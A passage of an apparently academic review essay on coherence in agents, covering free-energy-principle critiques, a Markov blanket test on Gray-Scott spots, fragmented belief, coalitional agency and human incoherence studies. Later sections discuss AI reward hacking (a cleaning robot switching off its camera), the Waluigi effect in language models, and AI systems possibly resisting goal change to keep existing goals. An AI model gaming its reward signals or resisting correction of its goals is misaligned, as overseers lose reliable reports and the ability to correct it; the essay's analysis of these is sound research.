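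*Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* (Pearson, 2026) summarises two other objections, both about what a blanket is. Bruineberg and colleagues argued in 2022 that writers on the principle confuse a statistical pattern with a real boundary that influences pass through. Raja and colleagues described a "Markov blanket trick" in 2021, in which a researcher draws the boundary after the fact and can then describe any dynamics as inference.

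### A test on self-replicating spots

Pearson wanted to know whether something that looks like an organism has a Markov blanket even when no one has chosen its boundary to produce one. The Gray–Scott model describes two chemicals spreading over a surface. A substrate flows in everywhere, and an activator uses it to make more of itself. Pearson had shown in 1993 that the activator can form spots that grow, stretch and divide. Crowded spots compete for substrate, and some die.

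For each spot, Pearson measured the average concentration of activator in its core and in a ring just outside its edge. The proposed blanket was the flux, the net flow of each chemical across the edge. If the flux were a blanket, the two concentrations would be unrelated among spots with the same flux.

Friston's criteria also require a boundary that changes slowly and a distinction between incoming and outgoing influences. The spots met both requirements fairly well. A typical spot moved only about 3% of its radius in the time the surrounding chemicals take to settle, although its flux did not change more slowly than the ring. Substrate flowed in and activator flowed out in every case, but Pearson's definition of a spot nearly guarantees this.

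The main run provided 96,315 observations of spots. The correlation between the core and the ring was −0.24, and it shrank to −0.19 after Pearson adjusted for the flux. The adjustment therefore removed about 38% of their shared variance. Another 2,500 runs gave figures between 38% and 40%, whereas adjusting for a blanket should remove nearly all of the shared variance.

Correlation detects only straight-line relationships, so Pearson also estimated mutual information, which is zero only when two quantities are independent. It was 0.075 nats without any adjustment. Conditioning on the flux raised it by 73%, to 0.130 nats, while conditioning on the concentrations at the edge instead lowered it by 19%, to 0.061 nats.

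According to Pearson, the rise occurs because flux depends on the difference in concentration between the two sides. Suppose the concentrations inside and outside were unrelated, and we looked only at spots where the inside was 3 units higher. An inside value of 5 would then imply an outside value of 2. Statisticians call a quantity like flux a collider because two causes affect it, and holding it fixed makes those causes look related.

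Crowding, age and size did not explain the result. With a second way of outlining the spots, the mutual information rose from 0.086 to 0.148 nats. The exception was a group of touching spots that the software had to separate. In that group, the dependence was small and the flux removed most of it.

Pearson then tried a thicker boundary, a band of the surrounding chemicals, and measured how much information the core still carried about the area beyond the band. For comparison, Pearson repeated the test in places with no spot, using disks the same size as the spots, which had a radius of about 21 pixels.

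| Dependence in nats, by width of band | No band | 8 pixels | 16 pixels | 24 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
| Empty disks | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 |

Values at or below zero are noise in the estimate. A band about as thick as the spot's radius works as a blanket for the spot, but a thinner band works for an empty disk, so having such a blanket does not distinguish an organism from any other patch of the surface.

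Pearson also calculated a variational free energy for the spots, treating each core as if it encoded a belief about its surroundings. Averaged over 689 divisions, this free energy rose before a spot divided and fell afterwards. A crude measure of how far a spot's profile differed from the average followed almost the same curve (correlation 0.93). Nothing in the model's equations computes a belief, so a free energy that behaves as expected is not evidence of inference.

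Pearson states several limits. The core and ring are only summaries, so some other division of the full system might produce a blanket. The simulation has no random fluctuations, although Friston's argument assumes them. Pearson tested one setting of one model and could not prove that its statistics had reached the steady state the theory requires. The flux is a poor candidate for a blanket because it is a collider. Finally, the test examines single moments, whereas a blanket may concern histories. This last limit seems the most important, since the thermometer fails the test at a single moment but passes it with a complete record. The results are evidence against the idea that a visible boundary is automatically a blanket, but they do not test the version about paths.

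### Pendulums and strange particles

Even if every step held, it would be unclear what the principle implies about intelligent agents. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) defends the principle but accepts that it covers swinging pendulums and Watt governors, the spinning devices that regulate steam engines. We can describe each of two linked pendulums as inferring the other's position. The paper calls this "mere" active inference and reserves "adaptive" active inference for systems that select actions by expected free energy, such as a simulated bacterium that learned to seek out food.

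If the free energy principle covers pendulums, it does not single out intelligent agents. To restrict it to agents, we have to add a condition, and then persistence alone no longer shows that agents must minimise free energy.

Friston's own condition describes what he and his colleagues call "strange particles". A particle is active if it has active states, and conservative if random fluctuations hardly affect it, as with most large objects. A strange particle is both, and its active states do not directly influence its internal states. It can therefore find out what it is doing only through its senses, so its internal states encode beliefs about its own actions as well as about the world. In their example, a fish seems to an observer to be hunting for food, but the fish believes that something is propelling it through the water and delivering food to its mouth.

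Very simple devices may still meet the condition. In a heating system with no wire from the boiler back to the controller, the controller detects the heating only through its thermometer, so the system seems to count as strange. Friston and colleagues say that a thermostat has at most a weak sort of sentience, by which they mean behaviour that rests on inference. They are deliberately vague about how far ahead a strange particle plans. So the difference between a thermostat and a person seems to depend on how rich their models are, which the definition doesn't specify.

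The paper also derives expected free energy for conservative particles, but this derivation does not justify the preference for clear observations in the formula that active inference agents use. Conservative particles have no noise in their senses, so their ambiguity is always at its minimum. The paper suggests treating such noise as part of the outside world. The luck of the day at the traveller's canteen would then be a hidden state that each meal reveals. She would gain as much information there as at the new café, and would have no reason to prefer the café. The preference for clear observations comes from designers, who, according to the paper, keep the ambiguity term so that artificial agents will seek them out.

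### Finding a prior for any behaviour

The complete class theorem, from the 1940s, suggests another reason to doubt that the principle rules anything out. Roughly, any undominated way of making decisions is the best one for some prior belief. Suppose a commuter finds getting wet four times as bad as carrying an umbrella. Carrying it is best if she gives rain a probability above 0.25. If she carries one every day in a desert, we can therefore call her decision optimal by assuming she has an absurd prior belief that rain is likely. But no prior can justify carrying a broken umbrella, which takes effort and still leaves her wet when it rains.

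Friston and colleagues state a broader version of the theorem, that for any pair of behaviours and preferences, some prior makes the behaviour optimal. The broken umbrella is a counterexample if the commuter's preferences are fixed. But in active inference, preferences are themselves prior probabilities, and the broader version is true if we can choose these freely.

Suppose the creature that twitches on the ground can produce 100 different sequences of twitches and can feel which one it is producing. If we give its actual sequence a prior probability of 0.99 and divide the remaining 0.01 equally among the others, the actual sequence has an expected free energy of −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, while each of the others has about 9.2. Every twitch then minimises expected free energy, just as every twitch maximised utility in Shah's parallel argument.

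Friston and colleagues add that nobody can tell whether such a description fits what happens inside a system, because its internal states are private by definition. This seems too strong. They themselves mention that neuroscientists observe internal states with invasive methods, and Isomura and colleagues used recordings from neurons to test predictions.

We can also avoid triviality by fixing the prior before observing the behaviour. A prior that lists every movement in advance doesn't predict what the creature will do after the list ends. A prior for a body temperature of 37°C, combined with a model of how the body works, predicts shivering in snow and sweating in a desert. These predictions could be wrong, but they come from the particular prior and model.

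### A method for building models

Friston and colleagues largely accept the charge that the free energy principle is trivial. They call it almost tautological and compare it to the principle of least action in physics. Nobody could learn to throw a ball from that principle, but a physicist can use it to calculate the ball's path once the details of the throw are known. Similarly, they use the free energy principle to simulate an agent once they have specified its generative model, which is the part that experiments can test.

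This is a reasonable defence of the principle as a tool, and the forecasts for cultured neurons suggest it can be useful. But on this defence, the principle no longer supports the argument that agents must be coherent, because a method that can describe any persisting system can also describe an incoherent one. The robot diner, for example, minimises expected free energy each time it pays for another coin flip, and the derivation doesn't require its preferences to satisfy independence or its plans to be consistent with each other.

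### Living things and things that last

Some critics think the principle starts from the wrong fact about organisms. Unlike a stone, an organism has to keep rebuilding itself to last. Kiverstein and colleagues describe this as a network of processes that each depend on others, and it breaks down if they stop supporting one another. For instance, a cell's enzymes help make its membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes together. An organism also has to notice when it is heading towards danger and change course in time.

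Kiverstein and colleagues report an objection from Ezequiel Di Paolo and colleagues, who argue that organisms don't just return to a set of usual states. Embryos develop, caterpillars become butterflies, and people acquire skills that reorganise their behaviour. An organism's history changes what it is, and that history would leave no trace if the organism simply returned to a steady state. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that some systems keep approaching their usual states without ever settling into one, and that such systems can learn from their past. They acknowledged that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet built the models needed to show this.

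The version about paths answers part of the objection because it does not need a steady state. It still assumes that the rules governing the system stay the same over the period in question. This assumption may hold for a caterpillar over an afternoon, but it is much less plausible over its whole metamorphosis.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, argue that persistence is too permissive a test of agency. Pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms may all have statistical descriptions of the kind the free energy principle uses. Citing Nave (2025), they object that we cannot tell from these descriptions which systems produce their own boundaries and constraints. A candle flame, for example, melts the wax that feeds it but depends on a wick that a person made.

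López-Díaz and Gershenson separate four properties that writers often confuse. An autonomous system regenerates the constraints that hold it together. A goal-directed system tends to maintain the conditions it needs to survive. An agent also anticipates what may happen and adjusts how it interacts with its environment. An open-ended system can change what counts as surviving or succeeding. López-Díaz and Gershenson would still use active inference as a tool, but after establishing how a system is organised.

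These objections to equating life with stability are persuasive. It is less clear whether an intelligent agent must produce itself, because a system that somebody else built and maintains might still anticipate events and plan. Self-production also differs from coherence among beliefs or preferences. It requires a cell's processes to support one another, but a person whose cells meet this requirement can still believe a contradiction.

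### Whether agency needs the right hardware

*On the possibility of deep alignment* (Kiefer, 2025) keeps the link between agency and free energy but adds a condition about hardware. Free energy is energy minus entropy, so minimising it means spreading out over as many states as the energy allows. Kiefer thinks the constraints in a living thing hold its knowledge, and the tendency towards entropy drives it to act. The simplest example is a fire, which spreads by itself once someone has arranged the wood.

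In a digital computer, by contrast, engineers suppress physical fluctuations so that each bit is reliably 0 or 1. A program can represent uncertainty with stored numbers, but the random motion of the hardware doesn't affect its decisions. Kiefer compares this to a sign made of flaming letters, whose message would be the same if something else supplied the light. On this view, a genuine agent needs hardware in which physical variation and variation in belief are the same thing. Kiefer calls this a strong form of "mortal computation", in which the software cannot outlive the hardware.

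Kiefer concludes that simulated agents lack real desires. He thinks this helps explain reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designer did not intend. For example, a cleaning robot that is rewarded whenever it sees no mess might switch off its camera. People do similar things when they take addictive drugs, but Kiefer argues that people can also change their own drives, while an agent that only maximises reward has no reason to do anything else.

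Kiefer acknowledges that a minimal account of agency as change from within seems to exclude nothing, since every physical system fluctuates. The hardware condition is meant to solve this problem, so it is another answer to the pendulum dilemma. The argument for the condition depends mostly on what should count as desire. Kiefer doesn't present an experiment in which two systems running the same program on different hardware behave differently, and a digital simulation might reproduce the effects of physical fluctuations closely enough to behave the same way.

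Even if Kiefer is right about desire, seeking coherence does not require this kind of hardware. Internal Coherence Maximization, for example, runs on ordinary digital computers.

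## How agents act when their parts conflict

The free energy principle treats each thing as if it had one set of beliefs about its surroundings. But a capable agent might consist of several parts that are each fairly coherent but disagree with one another. Philosophers have studied this possibility for beliefs, and some AI researchers have extended the idea to goals.

### Acting on two maps

In *Logic for Equivocators*, David Lewis (1982) described a muddle in his own beliefs about Princeton. He believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes how someone with these beliefs might behave. If you ask him which way is north, he points across the street when he is on Nassau Street and along the tracks when he is on the train. In both places he thinks the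 street and the tracks are parallel, so he walks at right angles to them to get from one to the other.

Wherever he is, he acts on one of two consistent pictures of Princeton. In one, the street and the tracks both run east–west, and in the other they both run north–south. He never acts as if the town had an impossible layout. Egan therefore uses the philosopher Seth Yalcin's image of belief as an atlas from which a person selects a map.

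Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, propose describing a fragmented mind with a table of the information available to it in each situation. Their example is Jack, who rarely sees his neighbour, Beatrice Ogden. When someone asks how he knows her, he replies at once that she lives in 23-H, but when someone asks who lives in 23-H, he cannot say. In the version Elga and Rayo prefer, each situation has its own set of credences, and the rational choice maximises expected utility given those credences. A person could therefore maximise expected utility in every situation and still be incoherent overall.

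An agent can also act on two conflicting sets of beliefs at once. Egan describes a chess player who plays expertly while sincerely giving his classmates terrible advice about their own games.

With enough maps, this approach could explain any behaviour, just as some utility function fits whatever a creature does. Elga and Rayo respond that the situations in the table should be broad enough to describe the person's behaviour systematically. Limited access to information might also come from limits on how a thinker processes representations, which *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes from divided beliefs. Jack's slow recall therefore doesn't by itself show that his mind is divided.

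A person with divided beliefs can lose money. The man with two maps might pay 90p on Nassau Street for a ticket that pays £1 if the street runs east–west, and 90p beside the tracks for a ticket that pays £1 if the street runs north–south. He would have spent £1.80 and could collect at most £1, because the street cannot run both ways.

Egan argues that a divided mind is sometimes better than a unified one. If some of a person's beliefs come from an unreliable source, keeping them separate stops them from affecting her other beliefs. Someone who became convinced in a philosophy seminar that nothing causes anything may do better not to rely on that belief when playing billiards. People also have limited attention, and a driver in Baltimore doesn't need what she knows about the streets of New Brunswick.

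Egan calls repairing such divisions "defragmentation". A sensible way to defragment is to compare the evidence for the conflicting beliefs and drop the one with less support. This fits Worsnip's view that people feel pressure to resolve a conflict when they consider both sides together. But people often use new evidence to update only some of their maps. In one of Egan's examples, a power cut turns off someone's television, and he goes upstairs to check his email on a computer that needs the same electricity.

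### Averaging parts that disagree

An agent that uses its maps one at a time never has to reconcile them, but it does have to reconcile two parts that both bear on the same decision. Active inference usually combines them in an average weighted by precision, the inverse of each part's variance. Suppose one part predicts a value of 10 with a precision of 3, and another predicts 20 with a precision of 1. The weighted average is (3 × 10 + 1 × 20)/4, or 12.5.

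This works well if both parts are honest and make independent errors. But if the first part wants a result close to 10, it can claim a precision of 9, which makes the average (9 × 10 + 1 × 20)/10 = 11. It could also keep its true precision and report a prediction of 6.67, which would bring the average to 10. AI researcher Richard Ngo points out that the usual method also gives each part credit in proportion to its confidence, so it doesn't reward honesty.

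If the parts predict something the agent will later observe, the agent could detect exaggerated precision by scoring each part separately. For example, a part that reports a precision of 9 when its true precision is 3 increases the average surprise of its own predictions by about 0.45 nats. The agent can't check goals this way, because no observation shows how strong a part's preference ought to be.

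Averaging can also be the wrong way to settle a conflict between goals. If one part's goal is to stop at a village 10 km away and the other's is to stop at a village 20 km away, a weighted average of 12.5 km takes the agent to neither. Dishonesty isn't a problem in ordinary predictive coding, because the parts have no stake in the result. It becomes one only if the parts have goals of their own and can influence how much weight they get.

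### Merging two agents

Ngo thinks such parts are common. In March 2025 he proposed a theory of "coalitional agency", in which an agent consists of subagents that compete and cooperate, and that may have their own subagents. He defines a subagent as a roughly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals. It might be a person's beliefs and desires about one object if the standard of consistency is strict, or a whole ideology if the standard is looser.

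Expected utility theory's account of how agents combine comes from John Harsanyi, who showed that, under assumptions that seem reasonable, a group of expected utility maximisers that merges into a single one must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Ngo's objection uses two agents, Alice and Bob, who each value every extra cake as much as the last. Suppose the merged agent has ten cakes to divide, and gives Alice's utility a weight of 0.6 and Bob's a weight of 0.4. It will give Alice all the cakes, because that scores 6, while an even split scores 5 and giving them all to Bob scores 4.

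With equal weights, every division scores 5. The merged agent has no reason to prefer an even split, and a tiny bribe could persuade it to give everything to Alice or everything to Bob. Alice and Bob might prefer to toss a coin for the cakes, but no expected utility maximiser can prefer a coin toss to both of its outcomes. The loser would also want to break the agreement.

In the comments on Ngo's proposal, one reader replied that the example depends on Alice's and Bob's utilities. If they have diminishing returns, a merged agent can split the cakes. For example, if each one's utility is the square root of the number of cakes they get, splitting ten cakes evenly gives a total utility of 4.47, while giving all ten to one of them gives 3.16. If their returns don't diminish, both should be happy to give every cake to whichever of them is easier to supply, since each can expect more cakes that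 way.

Ngo agreed, but he thinks such deals work only in ideal conditions. Alice and Bob could lie about the cost of their cakes, and either would want to leave after learning that they would get no more cake. This is a better argument than the original example, because a weighted sum can produce a fair split but gives the members no reason to report their utilities honestly or keep to the agreement.

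Ngo therefore suggests that subagents should agree on a procedure in which each does best by acting honestly. In "I cut, you choose", for example, Alice cuts a cake and Bob picks a piece, so Alice protects herself by cutting it evenly. A procedure can also cover situations that nobody foresaw, whereas an agreement about outcomes would have to list every situation in advance.

### Markets, auctions and votes

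Ngo's proposed agent uses a different procedure for each kind of disagreement. For predictions, it uses a market in which subagents buy tickets they consider too cheap and sell those they consider too expensive. Suppose a ticket that pays £1 if it rains costs 60p, and one that pays £1 if it doesn't costs 41p. These are the prices at which the woman with incoherent credences was sure to lose a penny. A subagent that sells one of each is sure to gain a penny. Subagents will keep doing this until the two prices add up to £1, so the market corrects probabilistic incoherence by rewarding the subagents that notice it.

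A market works less well for actions, because a plan usually succeeds only if one subagent controls all of its steps. Ngo suggests an auction, using a framework that Abram Demski helped to develop. Subagents bid for the right to carry out a plan. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. A subagent that expects a reward of 8 but bids 12 will probably lose 4 if it wins, so it has no reason to exaggerate.

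To settle conflicts between values, Ngo suggests a vote in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Suppose one subagent wants to go to a party, another wants a quiet night at home, and each has half the votes. Each values its favourite evening at 10 and the other's at 0, and both value dinner with a friend at 7. They do better if both vote for dinner, which gives each of them 7, than if they vote for their favourites, which gives each an expected value of 5.

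But this compromise is also unsafe. If one subagent promises to vote for dinner and then votes for the party, it can expect 8.5 and the other only 3.5. The subagents need some way to enforce their promises, as Alice and Bob did with the coin toss. Ngo also notes that the prospect of bargaining gives subagents a reason to start from extreme positions.

The vote produces a probability distribution, and Ngo proposes scoring plans by how far their outcomes diverge from it. If the vote gives 0.5 to soup and 0.5 to salad, this scoring rule could be the one that made the robot diner pay for coin flips. A coalition does have a reason for the first flip, which gives both subagents a fair chance. To avoid paying for more flips, it would have to make the losing subagent accept the result.

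Ngo conjectures that expected utility maximisers bargaining over how to make decisions would often arrive at something like this agent. He calls the work vague and tentative.

### Objections to coalitions

A critic of the theory objects that useful agents are easy to build without subagents. A basic chess program searches through possible moves and scores positions by a fixed rule. Other programs learn various simple games from scratch while keeping their beliefs separate from a single reward signal. Also, if every agent had to consist of smaller agents, those agents would have to consist of still smaller ones, without end.

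Ngo replied that it ends with subagents whose tasks are so narrow that they hardly need to plan or form new concepts, such as one that picks up a cup within a second. *Notes on Compositional Agency* considers a different answer, that agency comes in degrees and each system's parts have slightly less of it than the whole.

The critic also doubts that subagents would remain a coalition, and thinks that any process that improves an agent enough will turn them into parts of a single system with one purpose. Similarly, the Portuguese man o' war is a colony of small organisms with specialised jobs, which work together so closely that people mistake it for a single jellyfish. Subagents might also pick a leader at random and obey it. Ngo answered that this wastes chances to compromise. In the example of the subagents planning their evening, each could expect 5 from a random leader but 7 from compromising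 on dinner.

Ngo's best argument for keeping several subagents is that they can check one another. One subagent might devise a clever, complicated plan, and another might know that such plans usually fail, even if it can't find the mistake in this one. An agent that forced both to use the same concepts could lose that warning. But the chess program shows that not every capable agent needs subagents, and the critic thinks an agent could keep several models without putting them in conflict. The critic later became less confident that Bayesian theory fully explains intelligence, but remained unconvinced by the argument for coalitions.

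### When every part can gain

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, made part of the theory precise. They represent each subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes, as active inference does with goals, and measure its welfare by the average logarithm of the probabilities it gives to what happens. They combine subagents by a method called logarithmic pooling. For each outcome, they raise each subagent's probability to a power that represents its weight, multiply the results, and then rescale these products so that they add up to 1 across all outcomes. The alternative, linear pooling, averages the probabilities.

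Suppose two subagents mostly agree about the evening and have equal weights.

| | Dinner | Party | Quiet night |
|---|---|---|---|
| First subagent | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Second subagent | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Linear pool | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each subagent has a welfare of −0.358 when acting alone. The logarithmic pool raises this to −0.318 for both, because it makes each subagent's least favorite evening less likely than a simple average would. The linear pool, which amounts to picking a subagent at random and letting it decide, lowers it to −0.445. Lee and colleagues proved that linear pooling can never make some subagents better off without making others worse off.

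If there are only two possible outcomes, logarithmic pooling can't benefit both subagents. The pooled probability lies between theirs, so if both favour the same outcome, the one that favours it more strongly loses. With three or more outcomes, both can gain, but for some sets of subagents, no choice of weights benefits them all. A merger that benefits a subagent as a whole can also harm its own parts.

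The gains depend on the assumption that each subagent, when alone, acts at random according to its own distribution. A subagent that always chose its favourite evening would have dinner every time and a welfare of −0.105, which is higher than its welfare in the pool. The theory therefore applies more naturally to language models, which often generate words by sampling from a distribution, than to agents that pick the best available plan.

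Lee and colleagues also proved that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be written as a pool of any number of different subagents. So we can't learn that a system contains subagents just by finding a way to divide it into them. Requiring every subagent to gain rules out some divisions, but the subagents in the remaining divisions need not correspond to anything inside the system.

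They apply the theory to the Waluigi effect, in which training a language model to be helpful seems to make the opposite behaviour easier to elicit. In their model, if the overall behaviour must stay almost the same, giving more weight to a helpful persona requires giving more weight to an opposing one. Training that was free to change the behaviour further would not need to compensate in this way. They call the analysis a theoretical baseline and don't claim to have found such personas inside any particular model.

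### Agents made of agents

In *Hierarchical Agency*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit wants a theory in which the whole is the same kind of thing as its parts. He argues that it isn't enough for agents to vote and produce a contract, because a contract is not an agent. Ngo's proposal tries to meet this standard by treating the market's prices as the coalition's beliefs and the result of the vote as its goals. Lee and colleagues meet it more simply, because pooling probability distributions gives another probability distribution.

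The free energy principle offers another way to describe agents within agents. A Markov blanket, the set of states that separates a thing from its surroundings, can contain smaller things with blankets of their own. *An active inference model of collective intelligence* (2021) applies this idea to groups of people and points out that members can pursue shared goals or neglect them in favor of their own. A blanket around the group therefore doesn't show that the members agree.

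Group behaviour can also arise without any member representing the group. In *Collective behavior from surprise minimization* (2023), simulated animals move together because each one estimates the causes of what it senses and moves to reduce its own prediction errors. Schools of fish can sense things that no individual fish can. *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (2026) treats a school as a single agent with a belief about which direction is darker, and proposes that the fish arrive at this belief through their collective movements.

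It is harder to show that a group of inferring agents is itself an inferring agent. *Spin glass systems as collective active inference* (2022) describes a case where this holds exactly, in which a group of specially designed agents behaves like a Boltzmann machine, the network that moves at random between more and less coherent states. But simple changes to the agents' models or interactions break this equivalence. So even if every part of an agent minimises free energy, the whole need not perform any useful inference.

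### Conflict as protection

Conflict between goals might even help an agent. An agent knows how well it is doing only through internal signals, and it could improve those signals without changing the world, as the cleaning robot does when it switches off its camera. *Irrationality as a Defense Mechanism for Reward-hacking*, a 2026 post written under Ngo's mentorship, suggests that conflicting goals make this kind of reward hacking harder.

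The post's example is a woman called Alice, who wants to be successful but can measure only how successful she feels. Applying to a prestigious university risks a rejection that would make her feel less successful, so she applies to a worse one that is sure to accept her. Suppose she also wants her friend to think she is successful, and feels guilty about taking the safe option. When she acts on that guilt, she applies to the better university and may actually become more successful. The post models her as an agent that chooses each action using one of two preference distributions, picked at random.

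The second goal helps only if it fails in different circumstances from the first. Alice's idea of what her friend thinks is also an internal signal, and she could protect it by avoiding the friend. A coherent agent could also get much of the same benefit by weighting both measures in a single utility function. One commenter asked whether the two goals would have to be combined in this way. So the example is a better argument for having several measures of success than for having inconsistent preferences.

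Another commenter thought people avoid fooling themselves because they care about doing "the real thing". Someone else replied that active inference fixes only the deepest preferences, such as body temperature, and lets others change. The post's author accepted that people game their own signals all the time and wanted to explain why they don't do it "literally to death". So far the idea is a hypothesis without a formal model or an experiment.

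### Whether bargaining is a way of seeking coherence

Bargaining can be a way of seeking coherence because it can reduce disagreement among an agent's states. Ngo's prediction market does this whenever a subagent profits from inconsistent prices. The two friends who shared a pizza also did this when their agreement gave the pair a complete ranking of the toppings. If the critic of coalitions is right, subagents will eventually serve one purpose. Ngo also expects coalitions to behave like expected utility maximisers once they can plan about the real world as precisely as the best programs play chess, a level he thinks is well beyond superintelligence.

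Agreement can also be an alternative to coherence, because the parties can settle what to do without changing what they want. After Alice cuts a cake and Bob chooses a piece, each would still rather have all of it. In the earlier post *Coalitional agency*, Ngo contrasts coalitions with his own argument that the goals of increasingly intelligent AI systems will become more systematic until they converge on a single aim. AI systems might resist this to protect their existing goals, and a coalition would let them keep several.

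Both answers could be true of the same agent. Its market could make its predictions more coherent while its votes left its desires in conflict. Its plans could also be coherent despite that conflict. For example, the couple arguing in the parked car might agree to visit the mountains this year and the sea next year, and follow that plan, even though each year one of them would wish they had gone somewhere else.

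## Measured coherence in people and AI systems

Most of these arguments concern imaginary agents, but psychologists have also looked for coherence in real people, and AI researchers have begun to look for it in language models. The studies use different standards of coherence. Most measure how coherent people or models are at a single point in time, and only a few test whether they become more coherent after a conflict is revealed or causes them a loss.

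### What incoherence costs people

If money pumps matter in practice, some people should have lost money to them. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) searched the literature for such people. They found 107 articles about intransitive preferences and money pumps or Dutch books, but none described a real person being repeatedly exploited.

They also looked for costs of preference reversals, in which people rank two options differently depending on how someone asks. Suppose one lottery ticket offers a high chance of a small prize, and another a low chance of a large one. A woman would rather have the safer ticket, but values it at only $3 and the riskier one at $5. A trader can sell her the riskier ticket for $5, swap it for the safer one, and buy that back for $3. She ends up with no ticket and $2 less. Of the 1,036 articles in this search, only four tested whether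 people lose money this way.

In all four, exploitation reduced either the number of reversals or their cost. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren found that people reversed their preferences 33% of the time at first, about half as often after three rounds of exploitation, and less than 5% of the time after nine. In a later experiment by Cherry and Shogren, all but 2 of 54 people had stopped reversing their preferences after three rounds.

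These experiments tested whether people become more coherent, and the participants did. Arkes and colleagues take the results to show that incoherence does little lasting harm, because people learn to avoid it. But the participants lost money before they learned, so the results also support a modest version of the money-pump argument, in which incoherent people can be exploited and therefore have a reason to change.

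When no one exploits people's preference reversals, the evidence on whether experience reduces them is mixed. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden found no decline in reversals over six rounds with real money. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer found that market experience eliminated the usual reversal but made the opposite one more common. The pressure on people to become coherent, like selection pressure on AI systems, seems to depend on their environment.

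Arkes and colleagues also asked about 1,000 researchers for examples of incoherence that had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. The researchers suggested ten studies. Only one seemed worth a closer look, and its participants had placed hypothetical bets. Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show incoherence is harmless, since most researchers never measured whether it caused harm.

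In one of the review's own examples, incoherence seems to do serious harm. Lindsey, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave legal professionals realistic rape cases in which the only evidence was a DNA match. When the files described the test's accuracy with conditional probabilities, 45% of the professionals found the defendant guilty. When the files gave the same information as numbers of people, 32% did. Arkes and colleagues use this example to show that consistency can serve a goal such as equal treatment. But it also shows that one person's incoherence can harm someone else, so researchers who look only for people who harm themselves will miss some of the harm.

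### Coherence, accuracy and success

Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) tested whether people with more coherent beliefs also have more accurate ones. They asked 125 academics, nearly all of them economists, about a screening test for prostate cancer, and checked whether each person's probabilities fitted Bayes' rule and how close they were to the medical evidence. According to Arkes and colleagues, the correlation between coherence and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

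This is good evidence that probabilistic coherence need not make people accurate, at least about one medical question, but weaker evidence that incoherence is harmless. Berg and colleagues report that men's beliefs about the test's benefits and harms did not explain whether they had taken it. If those beliefs had little influence on the decision, making them more coherent could not have improved it much.

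Some incoherent choices come from a sensible rule. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a polite dinner guest leaves the last apple in the basket, but takes an apple if there are two. Adding a second apple reverses his preference between taking one and taking nothing, which is not allowed under many theories of rational choice. But his rule is consistent, and so are his choices if we count "taking the last apple" as a different outcome from "taking an apple".

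Houston, McNamara and Steer calculated the best choices for an animal that has to find food in winter without being eaten. For some levels of stored energy, the choices that maximise its fitness form a cycle. Evolution might therefore favour intransitive choices in some environments, although the study did not observe real animals.

Berg, Eckel and Johnson gave more than 800 people 72 problems. Those who violated expected utility theory and consistency over time earned more on average, even after controlling for income, success at school and attitudes to risk. This counts against the idea that incoherent people usually lose, though it doesn't show that incoherence caused the higher earnings.

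### Cognitive dissonance

The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people seek coherence because having two thoughts that don't fit together feels bad. This discomfort, called cognitive dissonance, motivates people to change one of the thoughts or find an excuse. In Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025), the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji gives the example of a smoker who learns that smoking is deadly. The smoker could stop, but is more likely to question the evidence or remember a grandmother who chain-smokes at 90.

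Festinger defined dissonance as a relation between two thoughts, so his definition leaves out conflicts that arise only among three or more, as do Thagard and Verbeurgt's constraints. Checking every pair would also take a long time. Arkes and colleagues imagine someone with 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances, or 3,000 beliefs and almost 4.5 million pairs. According to the review, checking one pair a second would take more than six years of working days, but the correct figure is about 156 eight-hour days. That is still too long for anyone to check all their beliefs this way, so dissonance presumably affects only conflicts that come to mind.

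The standard test asks people to argue for something they oppose and then measures whether their opinion has moved. In many versions, some people are free to refuse, while others are told to do it. A student who opposes higher tuition fees can explain writing an essay in favour of them by saying that a researcher told her to. If she agreed freely, she can't explain it that way, so the theory predicts that she will become more favourable to higher fees. Her opinion conflicts with her essay by the standard of explanatory coherence because it makes the essay harder to explain, even though the two don't logically contradict each other.

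Croyle and Cooper (1983) found a very large effect of choice in an experiment with only ten people in each group. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues repeated a modified version of the experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They recruited 4,898 people and analysed the final opinions of 3,822. Most laboratories asked students to argue for higher tuition fees at their university. A third group instead suggested other policies for the university to examine.

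| Average score | Argued for the policy, free to refuse | Argued for the policy, told to | Wrote on other topics, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to refuse (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change since an earlier survey | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable (1–5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Felt conflicted (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

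The students noticed whether they had a choice, but having one made no difference to their opinions. Those who wrote in favour of the policy were about a quarter of a standard deviation less opposed to it than those who wrote about something else. Earlier researchers often excluded people who refused to argue against their own opinion, which tends to leave those who are easier to persuade. Vaidis and colleagues analysed the data with and without those who refused and found the same pattern.

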